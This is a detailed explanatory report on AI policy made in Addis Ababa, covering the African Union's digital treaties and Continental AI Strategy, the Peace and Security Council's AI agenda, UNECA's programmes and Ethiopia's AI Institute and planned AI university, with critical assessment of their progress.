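# Addis Ababa in AI policy: the African Union, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute

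## The organisations in Addis Ababa and the digital policies they had before 2024

Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia, is the seat of two organisations that make policy for all of Africa: the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, and the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), the UN's regional body for economic and social development. AU member states also keep permanent missions in the city, headed by ambassadors to the AU. Continental policy on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore passes through Addis Ababa at some stage, even when ministers approve it in Accra or Johannesburg. The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute is also in the city, but it reports to Ethiopia's prime minister and has no part in AU decisions.

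The UN set up UNECA in 1958. Five years later, African leaders signed the charter of the Organisation of African Unity in Addis Ababa, and the AU kept the headquarters there when it replaced that organisation in 2002. The AU has 55 members and UNECA has 54, because the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic belongs to the AU but not to the UN. AU states can bind themselves to common rules by treaty, while UNECA can only advise.

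### How the AU makes a policy, and what binds a state

A digital policy usually begins with a request from ministers or heads of state. The Infrastructure and Energy department of the AU Commission, the organisation's permanent secretariat, then writes a draft with a good deal of outside help. For example, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges contributors from UNECA, the African Development Bank, the regional economic blocs and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

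Officials from the African Union's member states review the draft in an expert meeting and send their version to the Specialised Technical Committee of ministers for communication and ICT. It then goes to the Permanent Representatives' Committee, where ambassadors in Addis Ababa prepare the business of the Executive Council, which is made up of foreign ministers. The Assembly of heads of state and government ranks above the Council and holds its main session in February. Both bodies decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The Executive Council can approve a strategy without sending it to the Assembly, as it did with the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, but a treaty goes on to the Assembly.

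The AU's cybersecurity treaty followed this process, and Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) gives the dates. It began with a ministerial declaration in 2009, and an AU summit endorsed the idea in 2010. There was a first draft in 2011, which the ICT ministers endorsed in Khartoum in 2012. Two years of consultation followed, during which opponents launched an online petition against the text. The justice ministers' committee checked the legal drafting in 2014, and the Assembly adopted the convention that June in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, five years after the ministerial declaration.

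A treaty is not yet in force when it is adopted. Each government has to ratify it under its own constitution and deposit the ratification document with the AU Commission. The treaty takes effect once enough states have done this, and it binds only those states. A state that has only signed it has signalled an intention to ratify. A strategy or policy framework requires none of these steps and creates no enforceable duty. The Continental AI Strategy, for instance, "calls upon" member states to develop national AI strategies, but a state that does not develop one faces no penalty. When such documents work, they serve as templates that a ministry can copy from to write a national policy, and donors and UN agencies will pay for related workshops.

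### The Malabo Convention

The Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, is the only one of the AU's pre-2024 digital instruments that is legally binding. It covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. One clause in the data protection chapter bears directly on AI. It forbids decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing of data to evaluate that person. In a country that has ratified the convention, a bank could breach this rule by letting software alone refuse loans.

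Most countries have not ratified the treaty. The status list that the African Union (2024) issued in July 2024 shows 16 ratifications and 21 signatures. Senegal deposited the first ratification in August 2016. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth, the last one needed for the treaty to take effect, on 9 May 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union* records entry into force on 8 June 2023, nine years after adoption. Twenty-six states had neither signed nor ratified, including Ethiopia, the host country, as well as Egypt, Kenya, Algeria and Morocco. Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified.

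The number of ratifications has barely changed since. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 in October 2025. The campaign group Youth Democracy Cohort gives 20 for 2026, but that would mean four ratifications in about a year after none in the previous twenty months, so the figure needs confirmation from an AU list. Campaigners in Kenya were still pressing for ratification in September 2026, according to Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026).

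Some other AU treaties have progressed faster than the Malabo Convention. According to the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, the African Continental Free Trade Area agreement entered into force fourteen months after adoption, and 48 states have now ratified it. The African Union counts 43 ratifications of its Youth Charter. Chatham House attributes the Malabo Convention's slow progress to its design. The convention covers three subjects in one instrument, whereas African parliaments have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, with differing definitions of cybercrime and standards of evidence. A government satisfied with its data protection law may have to reopen its cybercrime law in order to join.

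Commentators disagree about whether more ratifications would help against AI-assisted crime. Interpol's 2026 threat assessment, which drew on information from 36 African countries, found AI involved in 55 per cent of reported cybercrime, while reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Whitehead, in *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime* (2026), considers the harder problem to be that the continent's treaties are older than the technology. Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), argues that the gap is one of readiness. The second view looks stronger, because fraud is an offence whether or not a language model wrote the message. A newer treaty would also not supply the basic IT infrastructure for fighting cybercrime, which many African countries lack, according to UNECA's *Economic Report on Africa 2026*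 (2026).

### The strategy, the resolution and the data framework

The other three instruments are not legally binding. The Executive Council endorsed the Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020–2030) in February 2020. Its central aim is a single digital market across the continent by 2030. It treats AI as one of several emerging technologies that states should prepare for, and has no rules specific to it. It remains the reference text for national digital plans. In April 2026 African finance ministers asked UNECA to keep helping states carry out their digitalisation strategies within the strategy's framework, according to UNECA's *Report of the Conference of African Ministers of Finance* (2026). The ministers also recognised a "need for countries to implement and enforce continental frameworks", which suggests that many do not.

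The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted Resolution 473 in February 2021, a year after the strategy. The African Commission is an AU organ, but it sits in Banjul in The Gambia and is separate from the AU Commission. It monitors how states observe the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The resolution calls on states to keep AI, robotics and other new technologies with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control, and to make sure that their use is compatible with the Charter. It also committed the African Commission to studying these technologies. The resolution does not bind governments, but the Charter binds the states that have ratified it, which include nearly every AU member. A complainant could therefore cite the resolution as an interpretation of duties that a state already has. This gives it a stronger legal basis than the strategies,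 though it has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

The Executive Council also endorsed the Data Policy Framework, in February 2022. The framework recommends that states pass data protection laws, set up independent authorities to apply them, and agree on common terms for moving data across borders. This matters for AI because developers need data to train models, and a small country's data are more useful when pooled with its neighbours'.

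Some governments are using the framework, though slowly. Four years after its endorsement, the Republic of the Congo and Guinea were still drafting national data strategies in line with the AU text. UNECA's *ECA Quarterly* (2026) describes workshops held in both countries between April and June 2026 to help with the drafting, with support from GIZ, the German development agency. The Guinean programme trained 48 officials and brought 53 people together to settle priorities.

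The free trade agreement's protocol on digital trade, which the Assembly adopted in February 2024, would be a second binding instrument once in force. The AU's treaty table shows no date of entry into force, and in March 2026 government experts were still calling for faster ratification.

### What UNECA can and cannot do

The UN's Economic and Social Council gave UNECA its mandate in April 1958, which is to promote the economic and social development of its members and international cooperation in support of it. A conference of African finance and planning ministers steers the work and passes resolutions. The only body the ministers can instruct is UNECA, whose programme and budget they endorse, so their resolutions can only ask states to act. The 2026 resolution on energy for data centres, for example, "invites" states to cooperate on power and digital networks, "encourages" them to develop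 capital markets and "calls upon" them to find investment. UNECA's proposed budget for 2027 is $119.8 million for all its work, with no growth on the year before.

UNECA can influence AU policy indirectly by writing drafts. Two of its staff contributed to the Continental AI Strategy. In 2026 the AU's transport and energy ministers, meeting in Johannesburg as a Specialised Technical Committee, approved a package of frameworks that UNECA had developed on energy security, electric vehicles and other subjects. Such frameworks take their authority from the AU ministers and are not laws.

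UNECA's main research publication on the subject is the *Economic Report on Africa 2026*, which it launched in Tangier in April. The report argues that African economies have grown by adding labour, capital and land, while productivity has made a negative contribution. "Frontier technologies", a group that includes AI, could change that, but only where skills, electricity, finance and competent institutions are already in place. It therefore advises governments to focus less on expanding digital access for its own sake and more on these conditions. The report finds the steadiest gains in manufacturing and quick ones in services such as telecoms and fintech. Farming gains little, because most of it depends on rain and few farmers have machinery or a connection. Skills are scarce across the continent. Only 13 per cent of ten-year-olds can follow a simple written story, and enrolment in higher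 education is 9 per cent, against 42 per cent worldwide.

UNECA told the ministers that a 1 per cent rise in an index of readiness for frontier technology could yield about 2.26 percentage points of productivity growth over three to four years. This estimate, the report's headline number, deserves more caution than it has had. The gain is very large for such a small improvement, given that African economies grew by an average of 4.2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2024. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a 10 per cent rise in readiness would bring more than 22 points of productivity growth. It may describe how readiness and productivity have moved together in past data, but it is a poor guide to what a government would gain by spending money on readiness.

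Another figure, 5.6 per cent, has different meanings in two accounts of the same speech. UNECA's *Report of the Committee of Experts on its forty-fourth meeting* (2026) puts AI's contribution to the continent's economic growth at only 5.6 per cent. Bafana's *UNECA Warns Africa Risks Remaining Uncompetitive, Urges AI Adoption* gives the figure as 5.6 per cent of GDP by 2030 for Africa, Oceania and parts of developing Asia combined, rather than for Africa alone.

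### UNECA's AI programmes and their results

UNECA's oldest AI venture is the African Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, at Denis Sassou-Nguesso University in Kintélé, near Brazzaville in the Republic of the Congo. UNECA and the country's prime minister inaugurated it on 24 February 2022. Its partners were UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the Jack Ma Foundation. The centre was meant to do research on health, farming, trade and climate, and to offer master's degrees in AI and data science. UNECA's *Africa Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, the web page that presents the centre, describes these activities as plans. It gives no number of graduates and mentions no publications or systems in use.

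The same page lists smaller projects: a technology lab in Botswana, for which UNECA wrote the governance rules, and coding camps that have trained more than 35,000 participants since 2020. In Ethiopia, UNECA has supported the national digital identity programme since 2019. It has paid for consultants and helped to buy a licence for software that checks the quality of biometric data.

UNECA's largest recent programme is with Google. The two signed an agreement in 2024, and UNECA's *ECA and Google partner to unlock Africa's AI potential* (2025) announced a course for members of parliament and ministry officials called "AI Sprinters". It teaches the basics of AI and cloud computing, ways to assess a country's readiness, and how to write a responsible AI policy. Google has an obvious conflict of interest in teaching the future buyers and regulators of its products. The course's subtitle, "Capturing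 the Economic Opportunity of AI in Emerging Markets", emphasises economic opportunity rather than regulation.

By November 2025, according to UNECA's *ECA and Google deepen strategic collaboration* (2025), the partnership had supported 1,000 representatives of member states through workshops and policy events. That number covers all the events together, so it does not show how many officials finished the course or whether any of them went on to write better laws. The partners also planned to train 5,000 schoolchildren in robotics and related subjects. UNECA reported nearly 9,000 in May 2025 and more than 40,000 that November, so either the programme grew more than fourfold in six months or the later figure counts something wider.

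The November meeting also started work on a Regional Data Commons, a shared platform for African public statistics, with $750,000 from Google's charitable arm. If it works, it will be more useful than holding more workshops, because scattered and incompatible statistics hinder both planners and AI developers.

UNECA mostly convenes meetings. In February 2026 it held a webinar on AI and jobs with over 200 participants. In April, at its science and technology forum in Addis Ababa, it ran the African consultation ahead of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in June it held a conference on cybersecurity and AI. UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* lists speakers at the April consultation from governments, UN agencies, business and universities, and an AU Commission director was among those who closed the session. The consultation produced a report and an Addis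 Ababa Declaration on AI governance, which is easy to confuse with the Addis Ababa Declaration on the Sustainable Development Goals that another UNECA forum produced within days.

UNECA mostly publishes figures on people, events and money for these programmes. At the experts' meeting in March 2026, member states' delegates praised UNECA's technical help but asked for more evidence of its impact at country level and for proper monitoring to provide that evidence. A few days later, the ministers met and asked the secretariat to present future reports on the follow-up to their resolutions as a table.

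## The Continental AI Strategy and Africa's voice in global AI talks

The AU took five years to go from a first request to the Continental AI Strategy, but did most of the drafting in the last few months. In 2019 the ministers for communication and ICT, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked member states to form a working group on AI to study a common African stance, a continent-wide training framework and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. In November 2023 the ministers met in Addis Ababa and approved a "conceptual framework" with the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework early in 2024 and told the AU Commission to speed up the remaining work.

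The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft ready in May. UNESCO gave technical and financial support, according to the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), though the final version mentions only technical support. UNESCO clearly influenced the strategy, which recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethics of AI systems and its online course for policymakers.

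More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024 and unanimously endorsed the Continental AI Strategy. According to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for communications and science, wanted Africa's "unique needs and contexts" considered when the world addresses the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The Executive Council adopted the strategy at its 18–19 July session in Accra.

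The hurry was largely due to a UN deadline. UN members were due to agree a Global Digital Compact, a set of common commitments on digital technology, at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. According to the African Union, the ministers had asked for the AI strategy and an African Digital Compact as Africa's contribution to the global compact. At the same June meeting, they endorsed the African Digital Compact, which covers digital technology in general. They presented it as the continent's common vision, in which Africans produce technology as well as buy it.

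### Who is supposed to do what

The strategy sorts fifteen action areas into five focus areas. Four action areas concern the use of AI: in public services, in priority sectors such as farming, health and education, in private companies, and in start-ups. Another four concern capabilities, namely data and computing, skills, research, and the public's ability to judge information. Three deal with risk, through regulation, ethical principles and technical standards. Investment has one action area. Cooperation has three, covering work among African states, partnerships with other regions, and global AI governance. (A later chapter counts regulation as a sixth focus area, but the content is the same.)

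The document also has a "call for action", which divides the work among four groups.

| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| AU Commission | Write a five-year implementation plan, research the risks, hold a yearly safety and security conference, set up an expert group, find money |
| Member states | Write national AI strategies, train specialists and keep them in Africa, back start-ups, make rules for the safety of advanced systems |
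| Private sector | Invest in AI and help to build datasets, computing capacity and skills |
| Development partners | Support AI for farming, health, education and climate adaptation, and help states with data, compute and skills |

The strategy gives member states the largest share of the work. Governments should first check whether existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, competition and personal data, already cover the harms AI can do. They should then look for gaps, such as the rights of gig workers, standards for buying AI for public use, and approval of AI as a medical device. The strategy also provides for independent oversight bodies that can give people redress, and for public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, the groups affected, any incidents, and how to complain. These proposals are sensible, but most governments still had much to do. When the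 Executive Council adopted the strategy, only six countries had a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

Funding for the strategy is supposed to come mainly from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own AI capabilities. But the chapters on investment and resource mobilisation include no cost estimate, and the long lists of "associated actions" seldom name a responsible body.

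One of the economic figures is also wrong. The African Union says AI could contribute up to $1.5 trillion to Africa, or 6 per cent of the continent's GDP, but elsewhere gives that GDP as about $3.4 trillion. Six per cent of that is about $200 billion, while $1.5 trillion would be 44 per cent.

### The safety provisions

The most ambitious safety provision is a "regional independent AI Ethics Board". It would review applications from research groups that want to develop new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The text sets no threshold for "large-scale", does not require developers to apply and gives the board no power to refuse applications. Most large models come from American and Chinese companies, which would have no reason to submit a project unless African states legally required it.

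The strategy also provides for an expert group to assess AI's impact on peace and security, a centre of excellence to analyse risks to political systems and critical infrastructure, and an Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa. The AU Commission is to coordinate and lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The reference to existential risk is notable in a document mostly about development, but the strategy does not specify these risks.

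The strategy's definition of safety is closer to cybersecurity. An AI system counts as safe and secure if intruders cannot get in, data do not leak, and operators quickly find and contain any breach. A system could meet all these conditions and still pursue a goal nobody intended, the problem Moorosi had raised. The strategy comes closer to this problem in a passage on military AI. If a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side may raise its threat posture, the other may respond in kind, and the prediction may help cause the conflict.

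### From the timetable to late 2026

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only in the second phase, which begins in 2028. The first phase ends this month, and progress on its main items has been uneven.

The implementation plan was the Commission's first task. The EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* carries a text that describes the AU as already supporting member states through a "five-year Implementation Plan". The plan does not appear to be public. It is separate from the *Roadmap* (2025) on regulation and responsible adoption that AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, issued in February 2025.

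The advisory board was also due by the end of 2026. Under the strategy, it would help the AU and its member states with research on governance, technical assistance and training for policymakers across all fields. This general board has no clear equivalent yet. The AU has an AI Advisory Group, but the Peace and Security Council asked for it, and it covers governance, peace and security. It matches the strategy's expert group much more closely than the advisory board.

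There is no evidence that the ethics board exists. The Peace and Security Council did not mention the board in April 2026, when it listed the AI institutions it wanted the AU to have.

No edition of the safety conference has been confirmed either, though the AU has held or backed several other AI events. The largest in Addis Ababa was the High-Level Policy Dialogue of May 2025, which the Commission organised with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025) reports participants from over 40 African countries. Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, told them that more than 83 per cent of funding for African AI start-ups in early 2025 had gone to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. In the closing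 communiqué, the participants declared AI a strategic priority and committed to developing infrastructure, data and skills together, but the Commission's account of it gives no sums or deadlines. The organisers planned another edition for February 2026, but it is not clear whether they held it.

The AI fund is still a proposal. The strategy proposes a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine development finance with private and philanthropic money. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the establishment" of an African Fund for AI to pay for infrastructure and start-ups, especially those run by young people. The Council gave no target amount and named no contributors.

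Work on data has advanced further because it carries out the Data Policy Framework of 2022, which predates the strategy. The strategy includes a regional instrument for moving data across borders. The Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* describes a four-day workshop in Addis Ababa where national experts reviewed drafts on data sharing, cross-border flows and open data.

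### The Peace and Security Council takes up AI

The Peace and Security Council, the AU's 15-member organ for conflict and security, held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, the day the ICT ministers finished theirs. The Council's *Communiqué* (2024) contains three main requests to the Commission: a study of AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development; an Advisory Group that would report every six months; and a Common African Position, an agreed text for member states to defend together in international talks. The Council asked for the position "expeditiously", with the Summit of the Future three months away, and called for a Global Compact on AI. It also instructed the AU's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace to prepare a separate position on how the laws of war apply to AI in armed conflict.

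The Commission set up the Advisory Group nine months later, in March 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council's work. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* says the group has five members, one for each AU region. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a wider body that includes AU departments, UN partners and think tanks, with a renewable four-year term. Samson Itodo of Yiaga Africa chairs the group. In December 2025 it met in Nairobi to discuss its plans, including the Common African Position, which had been requested a year and a half earlier.

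The Council's second meeting, on 20 March 2025, was the first at ministerial level. The ministers repeated the call for a Common African Position and also proposed an African Charter on AI, an AU Watch Center to monitor AI developments and report on them to member states, a forum for sharing good practice, and training programmes. If the charter were a treaty, it would take effect only after enough states had ratified it, which took nine years for the Malabo Convention.

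The ministers met again by video link on 16 April 2026, with Ethiopia chairing. Morocco's foreign minister proposed African mechanisms to monitor AI and respond quickly to manipulated information, according to APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. Algeria wanted a single continental framework for AI governance, as APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026) reports. The director of the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute was among those who briefed the meeting.

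The study and the Common African Position were still unfinished 22 months after the first request. In the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), the ministers asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of both. Their wording on the charter was weaker than a year earlier. They advocated the "progressive development" of "frameworks/charter", which leaves open whether there will be a charter. They also told the Commission to explore an African Centre of Excellence on AI and encouraged a network of national AI centres.

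The AU is further along in applying AI to early warning, the collection and analysis of data on where violence may break out. In November 2025 officials from the AU and the regional blocs met in Kigali and adopted a roadmap for this use. In April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to add AI tools for risk mapping and prediction to its Continental Early Warning System step by step.

### AI sovereignty, local data and source code

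The April 2026 communiqué added an economic programme. The ministers wanted Africa to have "AI sovereignty in the entire AI ecosystem". The Institute for Security Studies defines AI sovereignty as the ability to develop, host, regulate and use AI without relying too much on foreign infrastructure, cloud providers and datasets. The ministers also supported industrial policies that promote data localisation, technology transfer and disclosure of source code.

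Data localisation means requiring companies to store or process data within a given territory. The communiqué does not specify whether that territory would be each country or the whole continent. Keeping data within each of the 55 states would undermine the cross-border sharing that the Continental AI Strategy treats as a condition for African AI. Continental localisation would fit the strategy better, but both versions need data centres and reliable electricity. African leaders put the continent's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 1 per cent.

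Disclosing source code would help less than one might expect, because a modern AI model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The communiqué does not mention weights. A government with only the source code could not run the model or learn much about its behaviour. Source code is more useful for auditing conventional software, such as a system that decides who receives a welfare payment.

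The Institute for Security Studies cites some critics who think the AU is trying to regulate something Africa does not own. This is a weak argument against regulation, since governments routinely regulate imported cars and medicines, but it is a stronger argument against the goal of sovereignty. The institute puts Africa's yearly infrastructure needs at $130–170 billion, against current investment of $80 billion, and recommends spending on power and connectivity first.

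### Ethiopia's prime minister as AU Champion

In February 2026 the Assembly designated Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. An AU Champion is a head of state or government who promotes a subject among fellow leaders. Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, lists the designation among the health appointments, next to the Tanzanian president's for maternal and child health. Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, emphasized AI more. Its *PM Abiy Appointed AU Champion for AI and Digital Health* (2026), published that April, presents the appointment as recognition of his leadership and quotes praise from the AU's letter to him.

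The role gives Abiy a platform but no power to make rules for other states. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the AU has the institutions to turn the appointment into binding and lasting policy. The unfinished items above support that doubt. Ethiopia was also in an unusually strong position at the April 2026 meeting. Its foreign minister chaired the meeting, the head of its AI institute briefed the other ministers, and the communiqué expressed support for its prime minister. The Council had planned to visit the institute the next day.

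### What Amani Africa thinks is missing

Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, published by Amani Africa, see the April 2026 meeting as the start of the Council's shift from treating AI mainly as an opportunity to taking its dangers seriously. They still find large gaps, including on the energy and water that data centres use and the effect of automation on a young population with few secure jobs.

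Dersso and Habu's most urgent criticism concerns weapons. Drones have become a preferred weapon in several African conflicts, and the two want the Council to look at autonomous weapons, AI-driven drones and algorithmic targeting. The Council asked for frameworks on military AI in 2024 and endorsed the principle of meaningful human control in 2026. But the criticism is fair, because the Council has not proposed a rule that a defence ministry could apply, such as a ban on a particular kind of weapon.

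On surveillance, they want a fuller human rights framework that covers biometric monitoring, facial recognition and digital tools of authoritarian rule. The 2026 communiqué refers to "privacy violations" but does not mention surveillance by governments. The Continental AI Strategy does list unlawful surveillance of citizens as a risk. Foreign ministers may find it harder to agree on such language in a security body, because it would target some of their own governments.

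Dersso and Habu's strongest argument is their warning about fragmented policy. The Commission's infrastructure department led the work on the strategy, while its political affairs department was mainly responsible for setting up the Advisory Group. The development agency has its roadmap, the human rights commission in Banjul has its own resolution on AI, and the prime minister of Ethiopia has the role of Champion. Events overlap as well. Since 2024, AU bodies have called for a continental AI summit, a safety conference, a forum on AI and peace, and an annual AI for Africa Conference. The Commission has limited staff and money, and some of these events could easily be merged. Dersso and Habu would like one AU-wide framework that draws on the Malabo Convention, among other instruments. That convention would be a narrow legal base, since so few states have ratified it.

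### Africa in the G20 and at the UN

According to the strategy, Africans have had little say in global AI talks because most meetings take place in rich countries and are expensive to attend, ministries often do not hear about them, and few officials can follow the technical discussions. African experts do take part, but many work for institutions outside Africa. The strategy suggests training for diplomats, a calendar of major events, workshops to agree on positions beforehand, and bids to host events in Africa. *Priorities for Africa* (Poni Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) argues that the stakes are high because AI's risks and benefits are unevenly distributed and Africa is more exposed to the harms.

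The AU has been a full member of the G20, the group of major economies, since 2023. South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and hosted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November. President Cyril Ramaphosa briefed the AU Assembly on the results in February 2026, and the Assembly decided to make the AI for Africa Conference, first held in Cape Town in September 2025, an annual event. This is a modest result, because the conference gives African governments a place to prepare common positions but does not change what the other G20 members do.

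The AU can plausibly shape global rules, at least at the UN. Its members hold 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, which gives other governments a reason to listen when those members agree. AU members have agreed on a difficult technical subject before. In January 2024 the Peace and Security Council adopted a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace, and the position upholds state sovereignty there. The ministers' work for the Global Digital Compact showed that the AU can move quickly when a UN deadline is close.

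On AI, however, the Common African Position was late. It was due for the Summit of the Future, but more than a year later, participants at a side event on AI in armed conflict, which the Tana Forum (2025) held with the International Committee of the Red Cross, were still saying that one was needed. The UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026. African participants prepared for it at UNECA's consultation in April, but that month the Peace and Security Council was still waiting for the AU Commission's draft of the position. It is unclear whether the Commission finished it before the Dialogue, or what part the AU played there.

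Even a finished common position would help the AU more in some talks than in others. Votes count when UN members negotiate a resolution on military AI, but much less when African governments want source code or data centres from foreign companies, which can decide not to sell in a small market. The AU's best chance with these companies is for its members to set the same conditions together, which would require national laws as well as a common position.

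## The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute and Ethiopia's AI policy and laws

Ethiopia had a government body for AI four years before the AU had an AI strategy. It began as a research and development centre, which Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed inaugurated in 2020, as Awol recalls in the Ethiopian outlet Shega. The Council of Ministers, Ethiopia's federal cabinet, replaced the centre with the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute (EAII) through Regulation 510/2022, which took effect on 23 April 2022. Worku Gachena Negera heads the institute as director general.

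The regulation makes the institute an autonomous federal body that answers to the prime minister, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Ministers Regulation No. 510/2022 establishing Artificial Intelligence Institute*. The institute can plan AI research, formulate national AI policies and support joint work between public bodies and companies. Its money comes from the government and fees for its services.

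### Builder, policymaker and perhaps regulator

The institute builds AI systems and helps write the rules for them. The University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI* calls it the national regulatory body for AI. That probably overstates its present powers, because Digital Policy Alert's summary of the regulation mentions research, policy and collaboration, but no licences, inspections or fines. The National AI Policy of 2024 does make the institute responsible for developing standards, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia* (2026), an Oxford University survey of AI in the country's justice system. The same policy leaves oversight to the Ministry of Innovation and Technology, which may find it hard to overrule a body that reports directly to the prime minister.

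The institute's lawyers are also drafting Ethiopia's AI bill. If the bill made the institute a full regulator, the institute would have to judge court and police software it helped build, and some of the agencies it supervised could be paying it fees. Ethiopia has few AI specialists, and spreading them thinly could weaken every agency. That is a practical argument for making the institute the regulator, but a better one for having it advise a regulator. The Ethiopian Communications Authority, which already supervises data protection, would be an obvious alternative.

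### What the institute has built

Most of the public claims about the institute's products come from Abiy. On 17 November 2025 he spoke at a ceremony for the institute's move to the former Ethiopian Broadcasting Corporation building in central Addis Ababa. The state news agency, ENA, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Institute Expanding Roles Across Health, Agriculture and Services* (2025) that the renovation took less than a year. ENA's main account of the speech, *Ethiopian AI Institute Becoming Africa’s Most Visible, Influential Institute, PM Abiy Says* (2025), gives no accuracy figure, patent number or test result for any product.

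Abiy counted breast cancer detection among the institute's biggest breakthroughs. Such software typically marks areas that may be cancerous on a medical image, such as a mammogram or an ultrasound scan. A doctor then decides whether to order a biopsy. ENA does not specify which images the institute's software analyzes or which hospitals use it.

Abiy called the technology "internationally patented", but no office grants a worldwide patent. An inventor can file a single international application, and national or regional offices then decide whether to grant a patent. Their examiners check whether an invention is new, inventive and useful, but do not run clinical trials, so even a granted patent would be weak evidence that the software detects cancer accurately. To judge the software, a hospital would need to know how many cancers it misses and how many healthy women it flags, preferably among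 patients whose images the developers did not use in training.

The institute also has a patented system for identifying diseases in coffee and other crops, according to Abiy. Such tools usually identify the likely disease from a photograph of a leaf. This could be valuable in Ethiopia, where millions of small farmers depend on coffee, but these systems often do much worse on photographs that farmers take in the field than on the tidy images developers use for training. Abiy did not say how many people use the tool, so it is hard to tell whether it has moved beyond a prototype.

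The evidence for the language tools is better. They cover Amharic, Afan Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Afar, and Abiy said the institute used thousands of hours of audio to make them. For a conversation between speakers of two languages, one program turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud, so a mistake in the first step carries through to the end. The Blavatnik School of Government describes transcription software in the federal courts and a similar project with the Supreme Court of Oromia, Ethiopia's largest region. This is evidence that public bodies use the tools, but not that the tools are accurate.

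The institute's work for government covers much more than AI. Abiy credited it with Mesob, a platform that offers more than 100 public services, and with software for the finance and revenue ministries and the customs commission. The institute also worked with the federal police to develop a mobile app, launched in May 2024, that lets people in Addis Ababa report crimes, upload photographs and share their location. Much of this is ordinary digitisation, which may well help people more than the institute's patented inventions do but is little evidence of its strength in AI research.

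Abiy also said that the institute designs hardware and is improving its ability to produce drones. ENA does not say whether the drones are civilian or military, which matters because the AU's Peace and Security Council has been asking for frameworks on military AI.

### The Medemer University of Artificial Intelligence

The government's largest AI project in education is a new university in Addis Ababa. Its name, Medemer, is an Amharic word for synergy and the title of a series of books by Abiy. When he announced the plan, he said the university would produce up to 1,000 graduates a year and reserve 100 scholarships for students from across Africa. Its model is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates.

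On 3 February 2026 Abiy told parliament that construction was under way and that the university would open in the next Ethiopian year, which began in September 2026. In ENA's *Ethiopia's First AI University to Become Functional Next Ethiopian Year* (2026), he describes it as the second largest of its kind in the world. He had earlier made a different claim, that it was the second university in the world devoted only to AI.

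The cabinet approved the founding regulation at the end of that month. StockMarket.et's *Ethiopia Establishes AI University, Approves Major Loan Agreements and New Tourism Policy* (2026) reports that the regulation makes the university autonomous and takes effect on publication in the federal gazette.

The buildings are taking longer. In July 2026 Abiy said that construction would finish in six to seven months, around January or February 2027, according to an ENA report in allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Education Sector Records Historic Progress, Says PM Abiy* (2026). At the end of October he was still saying that Ethiopia "is establishing" the university, and in November Worku also described it as a future institution that would train scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. There is no sign that teaching has begun. The government has until September 2027, when the Ethiopian year ends, to meet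 its deadline. The campus will also need professors and students, but Abiy has said much more about the quality of the construction than about either.

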